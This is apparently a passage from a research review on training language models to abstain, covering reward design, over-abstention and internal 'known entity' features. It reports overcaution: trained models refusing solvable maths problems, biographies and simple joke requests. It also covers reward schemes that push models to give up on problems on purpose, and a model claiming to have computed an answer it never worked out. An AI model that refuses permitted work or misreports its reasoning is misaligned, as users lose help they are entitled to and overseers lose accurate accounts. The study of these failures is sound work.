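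The reward does give the model a reason to decline some solvable problems. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem has no answer, and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it has one. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so abstaining is better when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If a model can't tell which problems are faulty, $u$ is 0.1, and it should decline only those it has less than an 11% chance of solving. If half the training problems are faulty, it should decline every problem. With a half-and-half mixture, average accuracy on the solvable sets did fall, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% of the changes had not worked as intended. Some of those problems were presumably still solvable, so the model earned points for declining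 problems it might have solved.

### Learning to judge a solution

A later study, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), supplies part of the missing control. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 23,000 SUM problems and 57,000 solvable ones, then trained them with reinforcement learning on maths. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which includes answerable questions on many subjects. The 14-billion-parameter SUM-trained model got 76.7% of the answerable questions right, against 85.2% for a model trained by the researchers' own method. When the prompt invited the models to abstain, the figures fell to 68.1% and 84.0%. Much of the gap came from the SUM-trained model refusing questions that had answers.

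Training on unanswerable maths can therefore cause over-abstention well beyond maths, which makes the results on SelfAware look less impressive. However, Li and colleagues used a different training method, teaching abstention by fine-tuning on a set of examples of which nearly 30% were unanswerable. The over-abstention would not have been apparent from F1, the usual summary score, because the model trained on SUM had the higher F1. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines (recall) with the share of its abstentions that are justified (precision).

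Their own method, cognitive pairwise training, contains no examples of saying "I don't know". It works as follows:

1. Several models write solutions to the same maths problem.
2. A much larger model compares two of the solutions for correctness, logic, clarity and efficiency, and decides which is more trustworthy or whether they are equally good or bad. It does this eight times, and the researchers keep the pair if at least five of the verdicts agree.
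3. The model in training learns to write a short comparison of the two solutions and give the same verdict.
4. It then goes through ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on solvable maths.

The idea is that a model able to spot weak reasoning in someone else's solution may also notice it in its own. When not invited to abstain, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way declined 51.8% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, compared with 45.2% for a model that had skipped the comparison stage. Precision stayed at about 92%, and average maths accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.4%. Later reinforcement learning lowered abstention F1 by 1.2 to 2.6 points in the Qwen models that had skipped the comparison stage, but by at most half a point in those that had gone through it.

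Some of the benefit may come from more training. When Li and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a similar number of solved problems, the 14-billion-parameter model kept most of the gain, declining 49.8% of the unanswerable questions. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on extra solved problems declined 53.6% of them, compared with 49.9% for the one trained on comparisons.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over from maths to retrieval. They gave the 4-billion-parameter models 458 questions with retrieved passages that agreed, contained outdated information, or conflicted without consensus. In the last case, the right response was to abstain. The table includes a model that received a round of reinforcement learning to encourage abstention.

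| Model | Passages agree | Outdated information | No consensus | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.4% | 51.2% | 42.1% | 52.8% |
| Ordinary maths training | 76.7% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 51.4% |
| Abstention training | 75.5% | 57.5% | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| Pairwise training | 80.4% | 61.5% | 35.1% | 55.1% |

Pairwise training helped most on questions the model had to answer. On questions where it had to abstain, the pairwise-trained model did better than the model given ordinary maths training, but worse than both the base model and the model given abstention training. Practice in comparing solutions seems to have made the model better at weighing sources against each other, but only slightly more willing to decline when the sources did not settle the question.

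### Training on maths itself

A model can learn to decline maths problems selectively if it is trained on maths. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder levels of the MATH dataset with a three-way reward, and varied the penalty for an error. Without a penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut its errors to 6.25% and lowered its right answers by only about 1 percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut its errors to 2.75%, but the model declined 34.4% of the problems and its right answers fell from 88.6% to about 63%. Compared with no penalty, it lost about three right answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error matters ten times as much as a right answer.

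Larger penalties can make a model stop answering altogether. Two studies from 2026 show how easily this can happen when models are trained and tested on the same kind of problem. Neither study tests whether declining spreads from factual questions to other tasks.

The first, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predicts the penalty at which answers die out. Let $p$ be the share of attempted problems that the model gets right before training, and $\lambda$ the penalty for an error. By the cost rule given earlier, an attempt is worth less on average than an abstention when

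$$\lambda > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 70.1% of its GSM8K answers right, which puts the limit on the penalty at about 2.3. They report payoff ratios, which can be converted into penalties. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering no more than 3% of the problems. In one run with a penalty of about 3, a little above the limit, it kept answering most of them.

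Bottman and Oblomkov explain such survivals as a race between rising accuracy and falling attempts. Just above the limit, training makes attempts rarer but also more accurate, and greater accuracy raises the limit. If accuracy reaches 75%, the limit rises to 3. The model keeps answering if its accuracy improves before it stops making attempts. To test this in a logic task, they compared the usual reward with one that had the same average at the start but was given for attempts at random, so accuracy did not affect it. With the random reward, every run that began above the limit collapsed. They did not repeat this comparison on GSM8K, where the evidence for a race is a single run.

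The limit depends on the model's average accuracy, but whether to answer should depend on the individual problem. With a penalty of 9, a model should still answer any problem it is more than 90% likely to solve, and GSM8K presumably contains many of those. The collapsed model declined them along with the hard ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* found similar behavior in logic puzzles, though it was temporary under a penalty of 10. Abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell to 10% as the model learned which ones it could solve. Under a penalty of 20, the model never recovered and declined everything.

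A measurement from Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task may help explain why models also do worse on easy problems. The model had to say whether a statement could be derived from certain rules. At the start of training, an update on one problem shifted the model's verdict on problems with the opposite answer about as much as on problems with the same answer. Training was changing the model's general preference for one verdict, and the model learned to treat the two kinds of problem differently only later. If "I don't know" behaves like those verdicts, training a model to decline hard problems would at first affect easy ones as well. Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure this for abstention.

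A reward for honest confidence can have the same effect without mentioning abstention at all. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, had models give an answer together with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. One of their rewards pays $1 - 2(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-2c^2$ for a wrong one. A model with probability $p$ of being right does best to report $c = p$, and then earns on average

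$$p\,[1 - 2(1-p)^2] - (1-p)\,2p^2 = p(2p-1).$$

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.4$, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by giving up on any problem it would probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues used this reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems. Its accuracy fell to almost zero, even on the easiest third of the difficulty scale, where a model trained only to be correct solved 53% of the problems. By the end of training, models with rewards of this kind could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues count abstentions as wrong answers, so the proportion of failures that were abstentions rather than deliberate errors can't be determined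 from accuracy alone.

The collapse did not happen everywhere. On BigMath, the same reward left accuracy almost unchanged, even though the model solved only about a third of the hardest problems and would have received a higher reward by declining to answer them. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the documents missing, correct answers fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and, proportionally more, from 21% to 10% on the hard ones.

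Halving the weight on confidence removes the incentive to give up. The reward is then $1 - (1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. If the model honestly states its probability $p$ of being right, its reward averages $p^2$, which is never less than zero. Trained with this reward, the model solved 51% of the easiest DeepMath problems.

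## Declining in long-form writing and open-ended requests

A biography or an essay contains many claims, and a model may know only some of them, whereas a trivia question or a maths problem usually has a single answer that the model either gives or withholds. In long-form writing, a model can abstain by refusing the whole request, leaving out the claims it doubts, telling the reader what it is unsure of, or writing less and keeping to safe generalities.

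Suppose a user asks for a biography of Teodora Lindqvist, an invented Swedish botanist, and the model can come up with eight claims. Five are correct: she was Swedish, was born in Uppsala, studied mosses, taught at Lund and wrote a field guide. The other three, about her year of birth, a medal and the city where she died, are false. In the table, a correct claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 1.

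| Response | Correct claims | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight claims | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Refusal of the whole request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The three doubtful claims left out | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, with the gaps flagged | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist who studied mosses" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Refusing the whole request avoids three false claims but loses five correct ones, so it is better than writing everything only if a false claim does more than 5/3 as much harm as a correct one does good. Omitting and flagging score the same, but flagging also lets the reader know that there is a date or a prize to look up. The table's scores apply only if the model doubts exactly the claims it has wrong. A model that is bad at telling its correct claims from its false ones might omit the field guide, which is correct, and keep the medal, which is false.

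The usual measure of accuracy in long answers can hide the information lost when a model refuses to answer. FActScore breaks a response into single claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. A refusal contains no claims, so researchers have to decide how to score it. *Stick to What You Know* counts it as fully supported, and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also treats a response without claims as correct. Under this rule, refusing to write about Lindqvist scores 100% and the full biography scores 63%. A test of long answers therefore also needs to count refusals and correct claims.

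### Training on trivia alone

No published study appears to have trained a model only on short factual questions and then counted its refusals and correct claims in long answers. Yang and colleagues come closest, because they trained only on TriviaQA and tested the model on requests such as summarising, creative writing and everyday correspondence. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 10, with an average of 8.62 before training, 8.61 for the version that puts its confidence into words, and 8.56 for the Multisample version. A second judge model, AUTO-J, gave averages of 5.56, 5.54 and 5.52, in the same order.

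These averages leave little room for widespread refusal. If GPT-4 gave every refusal the lowest rating and the other ratings did not change, a share $r$ of refusals would lower the average to

$$8.62 - 7.62\,r,$$

so a fall to 8.56 means that the model refused about 0.8% of the requests. The true share could be higher if GPT-4 was kinder to refusals or if the other responses improved.

An average rating can still hide refusals concentrated in one kind of request. If one request in 50 asked for a biography, the model could refuse 40% of those requests and lower the average by only 0.06. The ratings also don't show whether the model left out correct details or whether its remaining claims were true. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training has no significant effect on overall helpfulness. That is fair for this mixture of requests, but they did not count refusals.

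### Teaching a model to refuse what it cannot do

Some requests call for a refusal because the model lacks an ability rather than a fact. Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, studied instructions that are infeasible for a model without tools, such as changing a car tyre or booking a flight. Their most effective method was to identify the infeasible instructions in Alpaca, a broad training set of instructions and responses, and replace the responses with refusals. These instructions made up about 7.5% of the set.

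They then counted refusals on both infeasible and feasible requests. For the feasible ones, they also used GPT-4o to compare each response with one from Llama 2 7B Chat and calculated a win rate. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the refusal training.

| Model | Infeasible requests refused | Feasible requests refused | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 10.5% → 66.0% | 5.9% → 8.6% | 35.7% → 33.5% |
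| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% → 73.5% | 7.0% → 8.1% | 55.1% → 44.3% |

The smaller model's win rate fell by about 2 points, and the additional refusals could account for all of that. The larger model's win rate fell by nearly 11 points, although its refusal rate on feasible requests rose by only 1.1 points. Even if every additional refusal had turned a win into a loss, most of the drop would remain, so its other responses must have become worse. Another version, trained with extra infeasible requests, lost 12 points while refusing slightly fewer feasible requests than before. Counting refusals is therefore not enough to measure the harm from this training. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for keywords, which could miss evasive responses.

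### Fine-tuning on what the model already knows

*Stick to What You Know*, from August 2026, takes a different approach. It removes facts that the model doesn't know from ordinary instruction data, so that fine-tuning no longer rewards guessing. The experiments used about 3,500 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and compared several ways of rewriting the responses. One of these, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

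1. A second model splits each training response into claims.
2. It writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that confirms it and no more than two draw an answer that contradicts it.
4. The second model rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If it judges that too little is left, it substitutes a sentence saying that it has insufficient information.

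One response stated that a groundhog can eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. All ten of the base model's answers contradicted this, so the rewritten response has "a modest amount" instead. A model trained on these data learns to be vague or omit details, as well as to refuse. The rewriting turned 302 of 3,467 responses into refusals.

The Qwen 3 4B model trained with Recall Rewrite refused to write 252 of 500 biographies. The model trained on the original responses refused 4, and no other version refused more than 14. The Recall Rewrite model's FActScore rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but that score counts each refusal as 100%. It averaged about 52% on the biographies it wrote.

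The counts of true and false claims show how much accurate information the refusals removed. We calculated the figures below from the two models' totals and averages, separating the requests that only the Recall Rewrite model refused from those that both answered. The WildHallucinations requests cover 500 people, places, products and other things, and the model knows many of these better than the people in the biographies.

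| Test set | Requests | False claims avoided | Correct claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Refused (248) | about 5,100 | about 1,400 |
| Biographies | Answered (248) | about 1,900 | about 1,100 |
| WildHallucinations | Refused (54) | about 460 | about 470 |
| WildHallucinations | Answered (444) | about 840 | about 1,500 |

For the biographies, refusing to answer was a better tradeoff than trimming the answer. The ordinary model had so little accurate information about these people that nearly four-fifths of its claims were false. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Some of the claims that the automatic checker marked as correct were also of little use, because they were generic statements about a person the model had invented.

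On WildHallucinations, the refusals removed about as many correct claims as false ones, and the shorter answers removed more correct claims. For example, the model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although the ordinary model had made 21 claims about it, all correct. Refusing to answer at all can be sensible when a model knows almost nothing about a subject, but it is wasteful when most of what the model would write is true.

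The refusals depended on the answers in the training set as well as the refusal examples. In a further experiment, the researchers kept 302 refusals and 1,777 answers in the data and varied which factual claims they kept in the answers. The model refused 214 biographies when all of those claims were known to it, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. A model seems to need both answers that use facts known to it and refusals where the facts are unknown, which fits Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed labels.

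UnknownBench measures refusal on short questions, half of them answerable and half unanswerable. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with Recall Rewrite on recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined) and precision (the share of refusals that were on unanswerable questions). We calculated $d'$ from recall and precision.

| Unanswerable questions | Recall | Precision | $d'$ |
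|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% → 64.1% | 83.1% → 74.0% | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% → 66.3% | 79.0% → 71.4% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Real questions with an invented word | 50.7% → 79.1% | 67.7% → 62.6% | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest recall and the lowest precision of the methods compared. Its discrimination rose on one set, fell on another and stayed the same on the third, so it declined more often mostly because its threshold was more cautious. On the third set, it declined about 47% of the answerable questions.

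### Refused jokes and unrefused sums

The general benchmarks in *Stick to What You Know* show which other tasks these refusals spread to. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Recall Rewrite raised the score on HumanEval+ from 83.8 to 84.3 and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.4 to 55.5. It lowered the score on GSM8K from 83.6 to 81.3. The largest drop, from 57.5 to 54.3, was on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a required format. The average of the four fell from 69.8 to 68.9.

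The researchers also counted refusals on two of these benchmarks, which few other studies do. The model refused none of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and its additional errors were ordinary mistakes such as a missing step. On IFEval it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and opinions. When one prompt asked for a short joke about a man who works at the IRS, the model replied that it didn't have enough information. On prompts where its response contained no refusal, it scored 56.3%, compared with 56.5% for the ordinary model, so the refusals explain its lower IFEval score.

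The training data included refusals to tell jokes, so the model's refusals may not show that caution about facts spread to fiction. The rewriting step had turned the response to "Tell me a funny joke!" into a refusal. In seven cases, it substituted a refusal without removing any claims. One of those was a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. The model probably learned to refuse jokes partly from such mistakes, which developers could remove.

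Code also made up 31% of the refused training responses, compared with 14% of the others. The HumanEval+ score did not fall, but a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so occasional refusals might not lower the score.

Replacing whole responses with "I don't know" may do more harm in coding than in factual writing. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) compared "I don't know" training with its own method, which shortens responses to fit what the model can do, using a score that combines completeness and correctness. For Llama 3 70B, "I don't know" training slightly raised the score on Wikipedia-based requests, from 0.26 to 0.28, but lowered it on coding from 0.44 to 0.19. The shortened responses scored 0.33 on the Wikipedia-based requests and 0.41 on coding. The spread in the coding result was wide (±0.13), and the experiment compared ways of abstaining, so it doesn't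 show whether training on trivia affects coding.

### A reward for responses without errors

Reinforcement learning can penalise errors in long answers directly. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

1. The researchers took real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and kept those whose responses contained checkable facts.
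2. They saved up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt and dropped any prompt with fewer than three.
3. During training, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a search program finds the passages most relevant to each response.
4. A larger model compares the response with the passages. The response earns 1 if they do not contradict it anywhere, and 0 if they do.

This reward gives no credit for being informative. A flawless page earns 1, and so does "I don't know". The model could therefore score full marks by never telling anyone anything, and the training needs a second term to prevent that. It maximises

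$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original.

The penalty matters because of a known property of this objective. The best possible model gives each response a probability

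$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training raises the probability of every error-free response, including abstentions, by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose the original model, asked about a famous person, writes 30 error-free answers in 100 attempts, abstains twice and makes a mistake in the other 68. Once training has nearly eliminated responses with mistakes, the model answers 30 times in 32. For an obscure person, the original model might write one error-free answer in 1,000 attempts and abstain 20 times, so the trained model would abstain 20 times in 21. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly where it rarely gets everything right.

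Real training only approximates this. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and the model wrote brief, uninformative responses. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. But 0.001 did not cause the same problem in their main run of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the right value probably depends on the model.

In that model's biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so each biography had about 16 fewer false claims. This is much closer to the ideal omission in the Lindqvist example than the results from Recall Rewrite were, though the two studies used different models and checkers.

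Chen and colleagues also tried a graded reward, VeriScore, which scores a response by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. A graded reward can encourage padding. A response with four correct claims and one false one scores 0.8, and adding five obvious truths raises that to 0.9. Under the binary reward, it scores 0 either way, and only fixing or removing the false claim raises the score. The model trained with VeriScore did drift towards general statements and irrelevant facts. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests, and MBPP+ is a second set of programming problems.

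| Benchmark | Original | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| MBPP+ | 67.4 | 67.6 | 66.9 |

Neither reward changed maths or code scores much, and after binary training the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on these tasks were all within a point of the original's. Chen and colleagues think this is because the training prompts overlapped little with those tasks. The scores also stayed stable partly because the team stopped training if any of these general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so they were unlikely to report a version that had badly damaged the model's other skills. But this rule can't explain the difference between the rewards, since the model trained with the graded reward still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, even with half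 as many training steps.

The abstention carried over to short questions when the model was prompted to say "I don't know" if uncertain. On PopQA, which has questions about subjects of varying fame, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell by about 2 points. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, it abstained 27.5% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and right answers fell by about 5 points. Assuming the answers it withheld were like those it gave before training, its $d'$ was about 1.5 on PopQA and 1.1 on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

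This is good evidence that learning to abstain in one format can carry over to another without harming maths or code. But here it carried over from open-ended prompts to short questions, and trivia training would need the opposite. Practice at judging every claim in a long response may make a single answer easy to judge, but training on single answers gives a model no practice at leaving a claim out.

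### Short and long answers in the same training

Wang and colleagues trained on short-answer and long-form tasks at the same time. The short questions came from TriviaQA and from maths, and a quarter of the maths problems were unanswerable. They also turned TriviaQA questions into open-ended requests. For example, a question about who won a Wimbledon final might become a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. A third set of data contained requests for long answers about a supplied text.

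After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography requests in a FActScore test, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B refused about 20%. The table gives the average number of claims per response, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies. The LongFact test requires detailed answers on many subjects.

| Model | Test | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
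| Qwen3-4B | LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B | Biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B | LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

On biographies, both models avoided many false claims and lost few or no correct ones. On LongFact, where most of their claims were already correct, Qwen lost about 3.2 correct claims for each false one it avoided, and MiMo lost about 2.4. Each test had only 100 prompts, and the Qwen result on biographies is not very stable. A version trained without any check on its reasoning gave only 2.7 correct claims per biography.

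The share of responses with no errors is a less reliable guide because it includes refusals. For Qwen, it rose from 5% to 44% on biographies, but the model refused roughly 30% of the requests. If all those refusals counted as correct, only about one in five of the biographies it wrote was free of errors.

Training on long questions could by itself have taught the models caution in long answers, although Wang and colleagues say they carried it over from the short questions. The long questions rewarded refusal far more. On a short question, a right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing scored higher on average than guessing only when the model had less than a 10% chance of being right. On a long answer, the model earned 1 if every claim checked out and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for giving little information and up to 0.2 for bad formatting. The judge's instructions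 exempt disclaimers from fact-checking, so a well-formatted refusal would earn at least 0.8. A detailed answer would score higher on average only if it had more than an 80% chance of containing no errors. The models' caution also depended on the prompt, since a version tested without an instruction permitting refusal never declined an unanswerable question.

Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the training also encouraged very short answers. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training. The model then wrote more, but it was the least accurate of the versions they compared. Rewarding responses that a judge rated more informative than the original model's did not make them much longer, perhaps because the judge scored short, accurate answers above long ones full of mistakes.

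### Flagging doubt inside the answer

A model can also include a doubtful claim and state how confident it is. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained models to do this in paragraphs answering trivia-style questions, then tested them on writing biographies, which were not part of the training. The models stated their confidence throughout the biographies. The researchers had another model, Claude 2, convert each confidence phrase into a probability, using a study of how people interpret such phrases. They then compared these probabilities with how often the claims were true. The trained models' stated confidence remained informative for individual claims.

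This is the closest evidence that a habit learned on trivia can help with part of a long answer without making the model withhold the rest. However, the training responses were paragraphs, so the models learned to express doubt within a longer text, unlike a model trained only to replace short answers with "I don't know".

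## What the trained model responds to

Abstention training shows a model which questions to decline, but not why. In a typical training set, the questions labelled "I don't know" differ from the others in several ways at once. The model tends to get them wrong, they mention more obscure people and places, and their wording may differ too. There are four main accounts of what the model learns from this:

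1. Own accuracy: the model estimates its chance of being right and declines when that chance is low.
2. Familiarity: the model declines when it doesn't recognise the names in a question.
3. Surface features: the model declines when the wording, format or instructions resemble those that went with "I don't know" in training.
4. General readiness: the model has become more willing to decline anything.

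These accounts lead to different expectations for tasks outside the training set.

| Account | New set of trivia | Maths problem | Request for an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | Declines mostly what it would get wrong | Declines hard problems and solves easy ones | Omits or flags the claims it doubts |
| Familiarity | Declines questions about obscure names, even easy ones | Depends on what takes the place of a name | Declines obscure subjects, writes freely about famous ones |
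| Surface features | Declines if the questions look like those it learned to decline | Rarely declines, because the problem doesn't look like trivia | Rarely declines, for the same reason |
| General readiness | Declines more questions of every kind | Declines problems it could solve | Declines essays it could write |

Ordinary trivia can't show whether a model declines a question because it judges that it would answer wrongly or because the name is unfamiliar, since models usually get questions about obscure names wrong. Testing this takes questions about obscure facts on famous people, such as the name of Michael Jordan's first schoolteacher, which few models will have stored. A model that judges its own accuracy should decline this question, while one that relies on familiarity should make up a name.

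More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For instance, Yang and colleagues' model was more over-conservative when they tested it on new trivia questions. This could be because the model was readier to decline in general, because its ability to recognize what it knows worked less well on new names, or both.

### Familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they calculated

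$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f_{\text{known}}$ and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They also looked for features with the opposite pattern, then picked the ones that worked best across all four types of name.

One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another, the unknown-name feature, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined nearly all of them when they amplified the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when they altered the weights to stop the model from producing it. Amplifying the feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known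 player. The intervention was strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and its effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers found these features in the base model, before any fine-tuning for chat. Fine-tuning therefore probably connected "I don't know" to a signal that pre-training had already created. That would help explain why a few thousand examples can teach a model to abstain, and why a model trained on one set of trivia questions also abstains on others.

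Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that is active by default makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and the model answers. The model declines to answer when the question is about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

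The mechanism sometimes fails without any intervention. When Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the feature can still suppress the default, and the model then makes something up. These failures support the familiarity account over the account in which the model judges its chance of being right, because a model that made that judgment would have declined.

However, these are selected examples. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both teams also studied models that developers had fine-tuned broadly, and training on trivia alone might connect abstention to something different than it was in those models.

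There is also some evidence that models respond to their own accuracy. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered, and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The feature that best separated the two was active just before the answer began. Given one right and one wrong answer, its activation would pick out the wrong one about 73% of the time (a $d'$ of roughly 0.9). In ordinary text, it is also active on statements that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, for example, so it seems to represent missing information in general. But the model probably also made more mistakes about obscure names, so the feature may partly reflect how familiar the name is.

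### What could replace the name in a maths problem

If Claude declines to answer by default, something must suppress that default when a user asks for 36 + 59. A "known entity" feature probably doesn't do this, because the question contains no name. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts.

The model may be responding to the type of problem. If so, it would attempt a seven-digit multiplication it would get wrong, because multiplication is familiar, and decline an easy sum written in an unfamiliar notation. Or it may detect, while working through a problem, whether its steps are succeeding, which would be closer to estimating its own accuracy.

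An example from Anthropic fits the first possibility better. When asked for the cosine of a large number that it couldn't easily calculate, Claude sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have worked it out, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model. Familiarity with cosines may have been enough to make it answer. The example could equally mean that the model had no mechanism for checking its ability.

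Claude's descriptions of its own arithmetic aren't reliable either. It adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately, but when asked how, it describes carrying the one, as taught in schools. If a model used such descriptions to decide when to say "I don't know", it could be confident about a method it had not used.

The familiarity account could explain why Wei and colleagues' model declined nine in ten grade-school maths problems after fine-tuning on facts. Such problems are often about someone called Tom or Maria, whom the model knows nothing about. If the training strengthened a default of declining, these problems would contain no familiar name to suppress it. However, a general readiness to decline would produce the same result. Researchers could test the familiarity account by replacing Tom with a famous person, such as Michael Jordan. If familiarity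 is responsible, the model should decline less often, even though the arithmetic is the same.

### Words and instructions

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, provide the clearest evidence that trained models respond to surface features. They studied embodied question answering, in which a model answers questions about a building from a robot's camera footage. Their benchmark pairs 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that call for abstention because, for example, the object doesn't exist or the camera never recorded the event. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images, then repeated the experiment with random images and with none. They also trained two simple text classifiers, one using only word frequencies.

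In the table, the rates for answerable questions and the values of $d'$ follow from the published recall and accuracy.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned, real images | 83% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned, random images | 83% | 11% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no images | 86% | 13% | 2.2 |
| Word frequencies only | 85% | 13% | 2.2 |
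| Small text classifier (BERT) | 86% | 16% | 2.1 |

The fine-tuned model gave the same response to the same question in different scenes, even though the right response can depend on the scene. For example, "Who put the vase on the table?" is usually unanswerable if the camera arrived later, but not if it recorded someone doing it. The model still did very well by the usual measures, declining most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. But it did almost as well without seeing the building, and so did a program that counts words. Certain words, such as "who" and "design", were strongly associated with abstention.

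Answerable questions are therefore not enough of a control if they are worded differently from the unanswerable ones. The best control would be to ask the same question about two scenes, only one of which shows the answer.

These questions were about images. Trivia training may be less prone to the problem because its known and unknown questions come from the same collection. Some words could still give the label away, such as "soprano" if the model does poorly on opera questions and many of them contain that word. Training a word-frequency classifier on the same labels would show how much of a model's success such cues could explain.

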